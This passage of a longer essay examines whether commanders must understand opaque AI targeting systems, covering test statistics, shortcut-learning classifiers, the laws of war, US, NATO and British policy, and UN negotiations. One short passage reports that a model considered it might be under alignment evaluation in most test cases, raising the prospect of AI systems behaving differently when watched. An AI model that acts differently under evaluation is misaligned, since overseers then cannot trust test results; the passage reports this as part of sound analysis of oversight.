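### Soldiers' minds are opaque too

Defenders of opaque systems also ask why software's decisions should need better explanations than people's. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that this demand is a double standard. A judge gives reasons for a sentence but cannot report how her brain weighed the factors, and she may have found those reasons afterwards. The authors think people should expect roughly the same from software as from a judge: the main factors and how much each counted. The standard should be as strict as the stakes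 require, whether a person or software makes the decision.

Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, applies similar evidence to soldiers. In one experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said they chose it because they liked the box or because their mother used it. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly swapped the pictures before asking for their reasons. People noticed only a quarter of the swaps, and when they missed one, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

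Kovite connects these findings with an attack in Afghanistan in 2011. American soldiers thought they saw men building a fighting position, at least one with a weapon on his back, and their commander authorised an air strike. The people they saw were girls cutting grass with sickles. The soldiers had come under attack in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite suggests that this led them to see what they expected.

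People may overlook all this because they overestimate how well they understand each other. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is why people object to unexplained decisions by algorithms but accept them from judges, recruiters and doctors.

There is good evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices, though naming a detergent is very different from calling in an air strike. But this evidence isn't enough to defend opaque weapons. Kovite uses it to argue for explainable AI, reasoning that people could correct software that revealed how it really worked, which they can't do with a brain. A soldier's stated reason is also useful even when it didn't cause his decision, because it gives others something to check, which a score of 0.91 does not. If he says he saw a weapon, someone with a better camera could look for it and see a sickle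 instead.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people may be as opaque as machines but says that their opacity is safer. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ with their data and goals. Sergeants know that a frightened sentry may shoot at a noise in the dark. The sentry will not mistake a school bus for a tank because of a pattern painted on its roof, but a neural network might. Hill calls the human processes "safe", which is too generous given what soldiers have done to civilians. But armies have had a long time to learn how soldiers fail, and they have sergeants, rest periods and courts martial partly to deal with those failures.

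Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard of transparency because people design algorithms but not each other. They discuss the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. Software that controlled the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Engineers needed to know about the sensor because they could change the design. Telling them that the software "believed" the nose was too high would have been of little use. Control over the design also makes people more responsible for what software does than for what other people do.

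The argument is sound, but the aircraft's software was not a learned network, and investigators could find the fault in its design. The drone's engineers have the same control over the design but know much less about what that design will produce, so they may owe an explanation they cannot give.

Even if people and algorithms should be held to the same standard, that standard would have to be strict for killing. For the most sensitive decisions, Zerilli and colleagues want regular checks on performance as well as certification in advance. When they argue that software is less prone than people to built-in bias, they also exclude lethal autonomous weapons, because those weapons are designed to do harm.

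### The handler and the dog

Wood compares opaque weapons to the dogs that some armies use in combat. A handler cannot read a dog's mind, but after months of training together he can usually tell when it will obey and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, one of which means that Buddy has found food and hopes to reach it first. A stranger would notice only that Buddy was sniffing, and a written description ("faster and more frantic") would not help much, because the stranger does not know how Buddy normally sniffs.

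Wood's later paper, *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, turns this into a proposal that each opaque system have a handler. The handler would take part in the system's training, try to trick it, accompany it through deployment and repair, and be responsible for what it does. He would also have to stop any strike he judged too dangerous for civilians.

This is sensible as advice about training. Someone who has spent months trying to fool the drone will probably know more about its trouble with fog than an officer who has only read the manual.

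The comparison with dogs is flawed in several ways, some of which the paper itself points out. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, but a network may fail because of a programming error, electronic jamming or training data that an enemy has deliberately corrupted. A dog's mistake is usually specific to the occasion, while a network's may reveal a general fault, which can affect many weapons at once. If an army has a thousand drones running the same weights, and those weights make one drone misjudge yellow buses, all the others will have the same fault at the same time.

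A handler's feel for a dog also depends on signs, such as the dog slowing down or pulling at the leash before it does something wrong. The drone's network can give a bakery van and a military truck the same score of 0.91, so the handler can't tell from the score that one of them is a mistake. He also needs time to get to know the system. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Andrew Rebera observe that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the old one. What the handler learned about the old model may then not apply to the new one.

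*AI, Trust, and Teaming* concedes in a footnote that familiarity does not translate directly into prediction, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Attachment can also become a problem. The paper cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot, even though robots are meant to keep soldiers out of such danger.

### What a clean test record proves

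Arithmetic partly determines how much a test record can justify. Suppose testers show the network *n* vehicles and it makes no mistakes. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the largest *p* that would still produce no mistakes at least 5 per cent of the time, called the 95 per cent upper bound. For small error rates, this bound is about 3/*n*.

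After 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. The network may be much better than that, but the test cannot rule out an error rate of one in a thousand, which would mean about 10 errors in 10,000 engagements. To lower the bound to one error in 10,000, the testers would need 30,000 clean trials. If engineers then retrain the network, the old trials provide little evidence about the new version, and strictly speaking the testers have to start the count again.

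Independent trials are also harder to obtain than they seem. For example, 3,000 frames from a film of one truck are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Errors also need to be independent when the system is in use, because errors with a common cause happen close together. If ten errors were spread over a year, an army would have time to notice the problem after the second or third, but it would not have time if all ten happened in one afternoon.

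A commander also cannot work out from an error rate alone what share of the vehicles she attacks will be the wrong ones, because that depends on what share of the vehicles the network examines are real targets. Suppose the network flags 99 per cent of real targets (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99 per cent of other vehicles (its specificity). If it examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are real targets, it will on average flag 99 real targets and 99 other vehicles, so about half the vehicles it flags will be the wrong ones.

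| | Real targets | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 99 | 99 | 198 |

Half of the vehicles the network flags are not targets, although it classifies 99 per cent of vehicles correctly. The proportion of mistaken flags rises when targets are rarer. If software with the same error rates searched the phone records of 100,000 people for 100 fighters, it would flag 99 fighters and 999 other people, so about 91 per cent of the people on its list would be there by mistake.

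A second check can help a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's. If another system with the same accuracy examined the 198 flagged vehicles, it would pass about 98 of the real targets and only one of the others. But two networks trained on the same pictures may both respond to mud, and the second would then repeat the first one's mistakes. It is hard to know whether their errors are independent without some idea of what each network responds to, though testers can look for shared errors.

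All of these figures assume that the test vehicles are like a random sample of those the drone will meet. If 9,000 of 10,000 engagements take place in conditions like those tested, and the error rate there is at most 0.1 per cent, those 9,000 would produce about nine errors at most. The tests put no limit on the errors in the other 1,000. The enemy also partly controls how many engagements fall outside the tested conditions, since he chooses where to drive and what to paint on his trucks.

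A test also covers only what the testers chose to measure. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons to them but doesn't check whether civilians are nearby. Such a system could still get a perfect score for finding vehicles. For the same reason, showing that a network makes fewer mistakes than soldiers requires testing the soldiers too, on the same task and in similar conditions.

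### Right for the wrong reason

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, would ask a question, and Hans would tap out the answer with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans did well only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer. Questioners tensed slightly while Hans was tapping and relaxed when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when they relaxed. Von Osten, who seems to have been sincere, was unknowingly giving this signal too. He had trained Hans for years and knew him better than anyone, so the case counts against the view that familiarity can take the place of understanding.

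Networks can succeed in the same way. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published a study of what they called "Clever Hans" predictors. One, an image classifier, recognised horses well. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its data carried a small line of text naming their source, and the classifier had learned to look for the text. It no longer recognised a horse after the researchers removed the text from the picture, and it called a car a horse after they pasted the text onto the car's picture. They noticed the problem by using a technique that marks which parts of a picture led to an output.

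Ordinary testing had missed the fault because the test pictures came from the same collection and carried the same text. Ten thousand more pictures from that collection would have made the testers more confident without revealing the fault. Testing the classifier on horses photographed by someone else could have exposed it without any look inside the classifier, but the testers would have had to suspect that the source of the pictures mattered.

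People often illustrate this danger with a story about tanks. In the story, the army trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees, and it seemed to work perfectly until someone noticed that all the photographs with tanks showed cloudy days and all the others sunny ones. The details vary between tellings, and nobody seems to have traced the story to a documented experiment, so it is probably a legend, and the horse pictures are better evidence.

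A further problem is that a system that can recognise a test may behave differently in use. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 per cent of cases, that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as intended.

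### Limits on place, time and target

If test results hold only for conditions like those tested, an obvious remedy is to use the weapon only in such conditions. *Practical Judgment* recommends something close to this as a last resort. Its default is that a commander should not deploy an opaque system. She should consider one only when she has so many decisions to make that her own judgement would otherwise fail, and neither her subordinates nor simpler software can relieve her. Limits on where and how long the system operates, and cautious rules for decisions, can then make up for some of what she does not know.

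Such limits can reduce mistakes more than improving the network does. Suppose the commander confines the drone to a stretch of front where 90 per cent of the vehicles are real targets. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, about one in 900 flagged vehicles would be wrongly flagged, compared with one in two on the busy road. If she instead left the drone over the busy road and engineers raised its specificity to 99.9 per cent, about one in eleven would still be wrongly flagged. A time limit also caps the number of mistakes before somebody reviews them, and leaves less time for the civilians who fled last week to come home.

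Limits on the type of target work best when something other than the network enforces them. A ship's gun that fires only at objects approaching faster than 300 metres per second will not attack a fishing boat, whatever else is wrong with its software. Wood makes a related point about AI pilots that beat humans in a simulated dogfighting contest. They are almost certainly opaque, but mistakes about targets are much less likely in a fight between jets. An order to attack only military trucks is different, because the drone relies on the network to tell which trucks are military. The order does not protect the driver of a bakery van if the network mistakes it for a military truck.

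The commander also has to know which limits to set. *Practical Judgment* says that this requires at least a minimal understanding of how the system works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be, and that anyone without this understanding should not deploy it. People set limits based on what they already think matters, such as the road, the hour and the weather, but the network may depend on something nobody has thought of. For example, the drone could be on the right road at the right hour and still misidentify a van because the first rain in months has covered every van in mud.

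Limits can therefore make up for a good deal of missing understanding in a few settings, such as the defence of a ship against missiles, where almost nothing else looks like the target and the conditions are easy to check. In those settings, a test record may give a commander as good a reason to fire as she has with any other weapon. Limits help much less with software that picks out suspected fighters from phone records, because fighters remain rare among the people it searches, they change how they use their phones, and often nobody can check the result independently. An officer cannot determine from the test record whether a man on that list is one of the 99 fighters or one of the 999 people flagged by mistake.

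## What the laws of war and military rules require people to understand

International humanitarian law (IHL), the treaties and customs that govern how people fight wars, mostly allows a commander to defend a strike by citing the weapon's test record. Its rules on attacks concern what an attacker expects a weapon to do, and none expressly requires the attacker to know why a machine produced an output. A commander may still need to know this in practice, especially when she has no other way to check a target.

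Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined. The United States has not joined, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) stresses that people must fulfil these obligations. Software may carry out technical tasks, but a person must judge whether an attack is lawful and remains accountable for that judgment. If the drone attacks the bakery van on its own, investigators will therefore ask what its commander knew when she launched it.

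### Distinction

Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. Under this test, a truck full of shells is a military objective and a van taking bread to a village is not, regardless of how the network scores them.

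Courts judge attackers on the information they had, so destroying the van is not automatically a breach. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had his troops lay waste to much of northern Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of unlawfully causing this destruction in 1948, because it found that he had honestly judged the situation as it appeared to him.

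Whether the commander can lawfully release the drone can depend on the road, even if the network's weights stay the same. She has the test record and what she knows about the road. If few civilians drive there, she can reasonably believe that the drone will hit military trucks, even if she cannot explain a single score. She cannot reasonably believe this about the busy road, where half the vehicles flagged by a 99-per-cent-accurate network are not military trucks. The Protocol also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military objective, and releasing the drone over the busy road comes close to that.

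The Protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, and it has a similar presumption for objects such as houses and schools. The law doesn't specify how much doubt is too much, so whoever sets a network's threshold for identifying targets, at 0.85 for example, decides that in advance. To decide responsibly, that person needs to know how often vehicles with such scores turn out to be civilian on the roads where the network will be used. Testers can measure that error rate without knowing what the network responds to.

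### Proportionality

Attacking a real military truck is still unlawful if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage she anticipates. Suppose the network correctly classifies a truck full of shells as military, but the driver has stopped outside the bakery, where twenty people are queuing. The network classifies vehicles and does not count people, so the drone would fire anyway. The commander has to know this, and she would not learn about the queue from an explanation of the 0.91.

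The commander also has to make this judgement before launch. The ICRC pointed out in its 2021 position that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. She can judge the likely harm fairly well if the weapon will operate for an hour over empty desert, but not if it will operate for a whole day over a town. The military advantage may also change after launch, for example if the gun battery that needed the shells surrenders.

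*Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Salmanowitz, 2018) reports a disagreement about whether software could weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Some scholars note that commanders already estimate civilian harm systematically, so operators could set acceptable levels of harm for particular objectives in advance. Opponents doubt that a weapon could track the relevant circumstances as they change, and they object to letting a machine make a value judgement.

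The rule covers harm that is incidental to an attack on a military objective, so it does not easily apply to the misread van, where the drone aimed at the baker. Lawyers can instead assess his death under the rules on distinction and precautions. But if the tests lead a commander to expect that one in every twenty vehicles the drone destroys will be civilian, she can forecast civilian deaths, and it would be strange to leave them out of her calculation.

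### Precautions

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain and several other states define "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances.

With the advisory version of the drone, an officer can verify the target by looking at the picture. The software might put a box around a van when she has a minute to fly lower and read the word "bakery" on its side. If she approves the strike without looking, she breaks the rule, however good the network's record is.

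When software flags a man because of his phone records, a commander can't check the flag by looking at him. A civilian loses protection from attack only while he takes a direct part in the fighting, so she needs evidence of what he did or of his membership in an armed group. If analysts could list the calls that led the software to flag him and she never asked for the list, she has hardly done everything feasible to verify that he is a lawful target. If nobody could produce the list, the flag is at most a lead, and she has to find other evidence before she attacks. In this case the law does require reasons based on facts about the man, but it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

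What is feasible also changes with technology. If someone invented a reliable two-second check that revealed when a score depended on mud, commanders who had it would have to use it, even if the Protocol were not amended. This limit to feasibility is a problem for critics of opaque weapons, because nobody breaches the duty merely by failing to give an explanation that is impossible to produce. But the presumption of civilian status still applies, and a commander can always choose a weapon she understands better.

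Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets a broader standard, under which the user must sufficiently understand both the weapon and the surroundings in which she uses it, and designers' decisions cannot substitute for her control. In the case of the bakery van, understanding the surroundings may matter more, since a commander who knows when the baker makes his deliveries can keep the drone on the ground.

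### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to examine new weapons before adopting them and to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. The United States has carried out such reviews under its own rules since 1974.

Reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. Salmanowitz explains that many experts, including those at the US Department of Defense, think autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves as long as some uses might be lawful. An opaque drone passes that test easily, because using it against an enemy column in an otherwise empty desert might be lawful. The useful part of a review is therefore the conditions it places on the weapon's use.

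Reviewers can measure an artillery shell's accuracy by firing it repeatedly and recording where it lands. They can test the drone too, but they would learn little about how it performs on roads that the tests left out. The ICRC adds that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because enemies hack and deceive them and because they interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. The drone is therefore likely to be less reliable in war than even a good set of trials would suggest.

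Retraining makes the reviewers' work even harder. In its 2006 guide to legal reviews, the ICRC advised states to review weapons again after modifying them. This is manageable for a missile that gets a new warhead every ten years, but the drone's engineers might retrain it every month, which would require new trials each time. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires new testing and evaluation after changes to a system's operating state, including those due to machine learning. An army can comply by freezing the network's weights between reviews. If the network instead kept learning in the field, reviewers would have approved its way of learning without approving any particular behaviour.

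Salmanowitz argues that explanation methods would help by showing the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from fighters, though they would not improve that ability. In a simulation, testers could see which objects the system recognised, which cues it prioritised and how it dealt with unfamiliar ones. Commanders could then decide which tasks to delegate, and investigators could trace a failure to whoever delegated the task.

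A lawyer can reply by citing the Protocol's wording. Proportionality concerns "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, and the ban on indiscriminate weapons concerns where their effects fall. If testers have shown what a weapon will do, these rules don't require anyone to know why it does it. This is the better reading of the text, and it supports Wood's view that it is more important for soldiers to know when a weapon works than how it works.

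But reviewers also have to set conditions for using a weapon in places where nobody has tested it. There, as with the canvas covers, how the system reaches its decisions is evidence about what it will do. Salmanowitz's case for explanations is convincing for this kind of evidence, provided the explanations are true. Her suggestion that a weapon could be allowed to fire only if its own explanation met certain criteria is less convincing, because a system that mistakes a bread rack for a gun mount may cite the gun mount in its explanation, which would then meet the criteria despite the mistake.

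### Proposals for stricter law

The ICRC and Article 36 both want new rules requiring people to understand autonomous weapons, but they differ over what people should have to understand about them. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The word "explained" applies to effects, so the drone's network could remain opaque if testers could reliably predict which vehicles the drone would attack over a given road.

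The scope of the proposed ban depends on the word "sufficiently". In its 2026 position paper, the ICRC says the user of any autonomous weapon "cannot determine in advance who or what will be struck". If that alone made a weapon's effects unpredictable, the proposal would ban every autonomous weapon, including guns that defend ships against missiles. The ICRC clearly does not intend this, because it would allow some autonomous weapons with limits on their targets and on the duration, area and scale of their use. Presumably, a commander must be able to predict what kinds of things a weapon will hit and within what bounds, but the recommendation does not specify how accurately.

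Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* proposes a duty of explicability, which it defines as the intelligibility of a technology's inner workings. The group borrows the idea from civilian law and policy, which have imposed such duties both on systems and on the response to people harmed by automated data processing. It argues that in weapons law the duty would prohibit some kinds of system outright, give reviewers a standard for judging weapons under development, and help courts assess how people used the permitted systems.

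The drone might satisfy the ICRC's rule over a well-tested road but fail Article 36's stricter rule. The baker's family would have reason to prefer the stricter rule, since it would require an army to use a weapon whose mistakes it could account for. But the rule might also require a navy to give up an opaque missile defence that performed better than a readable one, even though missile defences can be tested well. The case for explicability is stronger for software that picks out people from records.

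### Arbitrary killing in human rights law

Heyns, the UN rapporteur, used the word "arbitrary" partly in a legal sense. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights provides that no one shall be "arbitrarily deprived of his life". In 2018 the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant, said that a killing can be arbitrary even if domestic law permits it. The committee listed injustice, lack of predictability and lack of due process among the factors that can make a killing arbitrary.

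This adds less in war than it might seem to, because the committee regards killings that comply with IHL as generally not arbitrary. But it also says that states should generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets. If nobody knows what the network responds to, a ministry could publish its rules of engagement but could not fully disclose the criteria the drone uses to select a truck.

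The rule is much stricter in policing, where officers may use lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life. If a police drone killed the baker at a checkpoint, a score showing that he resembled past attackers would not establish that he was about to hurt anyone. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, a 2025 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to meet this standard because they could not read subtle cues in a person's behaviour, judge how much force was proportionate or talk someone into surrendering. These objections are about ability and human judgement, so they would remain even if the software were transparent. Opacity is more relevant to the report's concern about remedies, since victims may struggle to hold operators liable for conduct that nobody could foresee.

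A court can fault the authorities behind a killing rather than the person who fired. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) after officials told them the suspects could detonate a car bomb by remote control. None of the three had a detonator. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed what they were told, but it found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life. The authorities had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. By the same reasoning, a court might clear an officer who sincerely trusted a score but fault the ministry that gave it to her as fact.

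### American, NATO and British wording

Military rules go further than IHL in mentioning understanding directly, but their wording leaves a good deal of room.

| Text | Wording | What people must understand | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel" | Technologies and data sources | Binding inside the Pentagon |
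| Pentagon principle "traceable" (2020) | "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology" | The technology, its development and its methods of operation | Memorandum, which the directive applies to weapons |
| NATO principle "explainability and traceability" (2021) | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | AI applications | Political commitment |
| British principle "understanding" (2022) | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | AI systems and their outputs | Defence ministry policy |

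The American directive comes closest to requiring an explanation, but it does not require one for individual outputs. Engineers could comply with it for the drone without knowing why the van scored 0.91. The directive also requires controls that are "readily understandable to trained operators", which a box around a truck with a number beside it might satisfy. The Pentagon's "traceable" principle calls for auditable methods, data sources and documentation, which would help investigators more than the commander.

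Britain's principle is the only one of the four that mentions outputs. The same policy acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and allows people to audit "either the systems or their outputs" to a level that satisfies those responsible. A drone that uses an opaque algorithm could therefore meet the British standard if it had a good test record. NATO's wording likewise relies on review, verification and validation.

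Three of the four texts contain some form of the word "appropriate". The American directive's best-known requirement also uses the word, saying that commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the term was flexible because the right level differs between weapons and kinds of warfare. This flexibility is sensible, but it makes a breach hard to prove. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the risks.

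The directive's exclusions also include mines and systems "that are not weapon systems," according to the annotated text from CNAS (2023). A program that only ranks names for an officer may therefore fall outside the directive, although this is the kind of program from which she most needs reasons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favors updating the definitions.

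### What changed in 2025 and 2026, and who can enforce the rules

The main recent changes are American. According to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, NATO's revised principles date from July 2024 and Britain's current rulebook on military AI dates from November 2024.

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a strategy that put speed first. The strategy also redefined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for applying its ethical principles, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. The term now means using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy did not formally repeal the "traceable" principle, but the new definition does not address whether people understand a system.

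The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not require that anyone be able to explain or trace an output. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior". This could give agencies a reason to fund interpretability research, but engineers can also shape behaviour by training without understanding the result.

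The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. Senator Ruben Gallego objected that this might not allow enough time to analyze the dangers, including attacks on the wrong people, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the words "explainable by relevant personnel" remain in the latest public text, but it is uncertain whether the update will keep them.

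The Pentagon officials who enforce the rules also want the weapons. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". The Pentagon must notify Congress of waivers, but the baker's family could not sue over one. The White House memorandum also states that it creates no enforceable rights.

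The principles are even weaker for software that the directive doesn't cover. In NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the director of the GAO review, Alissa Czyz, describes the 2021 tenets that put the principles into practice as a memo and "not a department instruction". The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these problems are. But the division that promotes the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February, so it probably could not have checked the other projects.

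International humanitarian law is binding, and states can prosecute their own soldiers or pay compensation for breaches. The International Criminal Court can also try some war crimes. But prosecutors generally have to prove intent, or at least recklessness, which is hard when a commander sincerely relied on a weapon that had passed legal review. No international body inspects these reviews, and most states keep them secret.

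Congress could make some of the American rules harder to change. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the requirement of human judgement and the existing review process into law. The draft would also create a register of failures and near misses, and require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass it. If a system uses a hand-written rule, the logic to be recorded is the rule itself. The Pentagon might argue that a stored copy of the drone's several million weights also meets the requirement, unless Congress specifies that a person has to be able to follow the logic.

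## What states have said in the United Nations talks

A government can rewrite its own rules on military AI, as the United States did in 2026, so states that want a lasting duty to understand autonomous weapons have sought it in an international agreement. Much of that effort has gone into the CCW's group of governmental experts, which met in Geneva for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its task was to formulate "elements of an instrument", meaning parts of a future agreement that might or might not be binding. The group decided by consensus, so any of the CCW's 128 member states could block a sentence.

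In these talks, the dispute about opaque weapons came to be largely about four words: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. A weapon is explainable if someone can give the reasons for its outputs in terms a person can follow. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the four words "the abilities".

### From the December draft to the September debate

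The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked on a "rolling text", a draft that in den Bosch revised between rounds. The version of 18 December 2025 contains none of the four words (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

The text does contain much of what they mean. It would have prohibited the use of weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. States would have had to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change the parameters of its mission without a human, "including through real-time machine learning", and to provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". They would also have had to test weapons realistically and train commanders and operators, to ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". An army could have met all these requirements without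 being able to explain any score from the drone's network.

Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026) describes an online meeting on 28 January at which in den Bosch presented changes to observers. In its March statement on this part of the draft, *Box IV* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots went further and called for a legally binding text and for the deletion of a phrase that set the recommendations apart from states' legal obligations.

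By July the four words were back in the draft report, which the ICRC's August working paper cites. The draft then asked that weapons identify, select and engage targets in an "adequately" predictable and reliable way. In August, in den Bosch proposed removing "adequately", which some had found ambiguous, and applying predictability to a weapon's effects as well as its operation. The resulting clause recommended, roughly, that states ensure that these weapons work predictably and reliably, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable.

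Delegates debated the clause on Wednesday 2 September. The fullest public record is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a speech-recognition transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record. In it, South Korea's delegate agrees with Ireland that "I chair is not the ceiling, but the floor", where he evidently said "IHL". Individual words are therefore unreliable, but the delegates' positions are mostly clear.

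| State | What it wanted | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland | Keep all four words | Human judgement and accountability depend on them |
| France | Add "adequately" | Total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary |
| Turkey | Restore "adequately" | Nobody can guarantee that a learning system is absolutely predictable |
| United Kingdom | Add "sufficiently", drop "traceable" | Traceability is close to explainability |
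| India | Rework "predictable" and "reliable"; reservations about the other two | The other two have no common interpretation |
| Israel | Keep only "sufficiently predictable and reliable" | IHL does not require certainty about effects |
| United Arab Emirates | Avoid absolute requirements | The terms have no agreed definition |
| Russia | Define the terms first | Their meaning and application are unclear |
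| China | Delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" | States' sovereignty and differing circumstances |
| United States | Replace the clause with tests of reliability | IHL contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon |

### Judging effects beforehand and investigating them afterwards

Pakistan made the most careful case for the clause. Another paragraph of the draft required a human to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that nobody can determine this unless the weapon is predictable, meaning that its behaviour can be anticipated, and that the determination means little unless the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as anticipated. The draft also called for individual accountability and effective investigations. Pakistan held that neither is possible after an attack unless designers have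 built traceability and explainability into the weapon. Brazil likewise derived predictability and reliability from the need under IHL to anticipate and limit the effects of weapons, and traceability and explainability from accountability.

The first half of this argument is persuasive. A commander who sends the drone over a road has to estimate how many civilian vehicles it will hit, and she can't do that if nobody can predict its behaviour. The second half supports traceability better than it supports explainability. With good records, investigators of the strike on the bakery van could blame someone for setting a careless threshold without knowing why the network mistook the van for a truck. An explanation might let them blame more people, but accountability would still be possible without one.

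Italy offered a different and probably better reason for explainability. It said that understanding how a system reaches an outcome helps its developers and users find and correct biases. The drone's engineers, for example, could correct the network's reliance on canvas covers if they learned of it before anyone fielded the drone. Italy's argument requires accurate explanations but no theory of blame.

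Armenia connected the four words with testing and with safeguards against malfunction. The ICRC called them "bridging concepts" because they help users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, and so to apply the rules on attacks. In its earlier working paper, the ICRC had made the stronger legal claim that the clause, read together with the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, put into practice the existing prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. This argument provides a firm legal basis for requiring predictability but little basis for requiring explainability, since a weapon that reliably hits only tanks is not indiscriminate merely because nobody can explain its outputs.

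Some supporters cared more about keeping the words under discussion than about what they would require immediately. Ireland said that experts in several disciplines already understand the concepts, and that it was vital to pass them on to later negotiators. Norway said that the group was proposing elements for future work, so states did not need to agree fully on what each term meant. South Korea suggested moving the words to a separate paragraph that would only encourage states to pursue them.

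### How predictable is predictable enough

France welcomed the return of the four words but wanted "adequately" in front of them, as in the group's 2023 report. It reasoned that these weapons will contain machine learning, and that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary.

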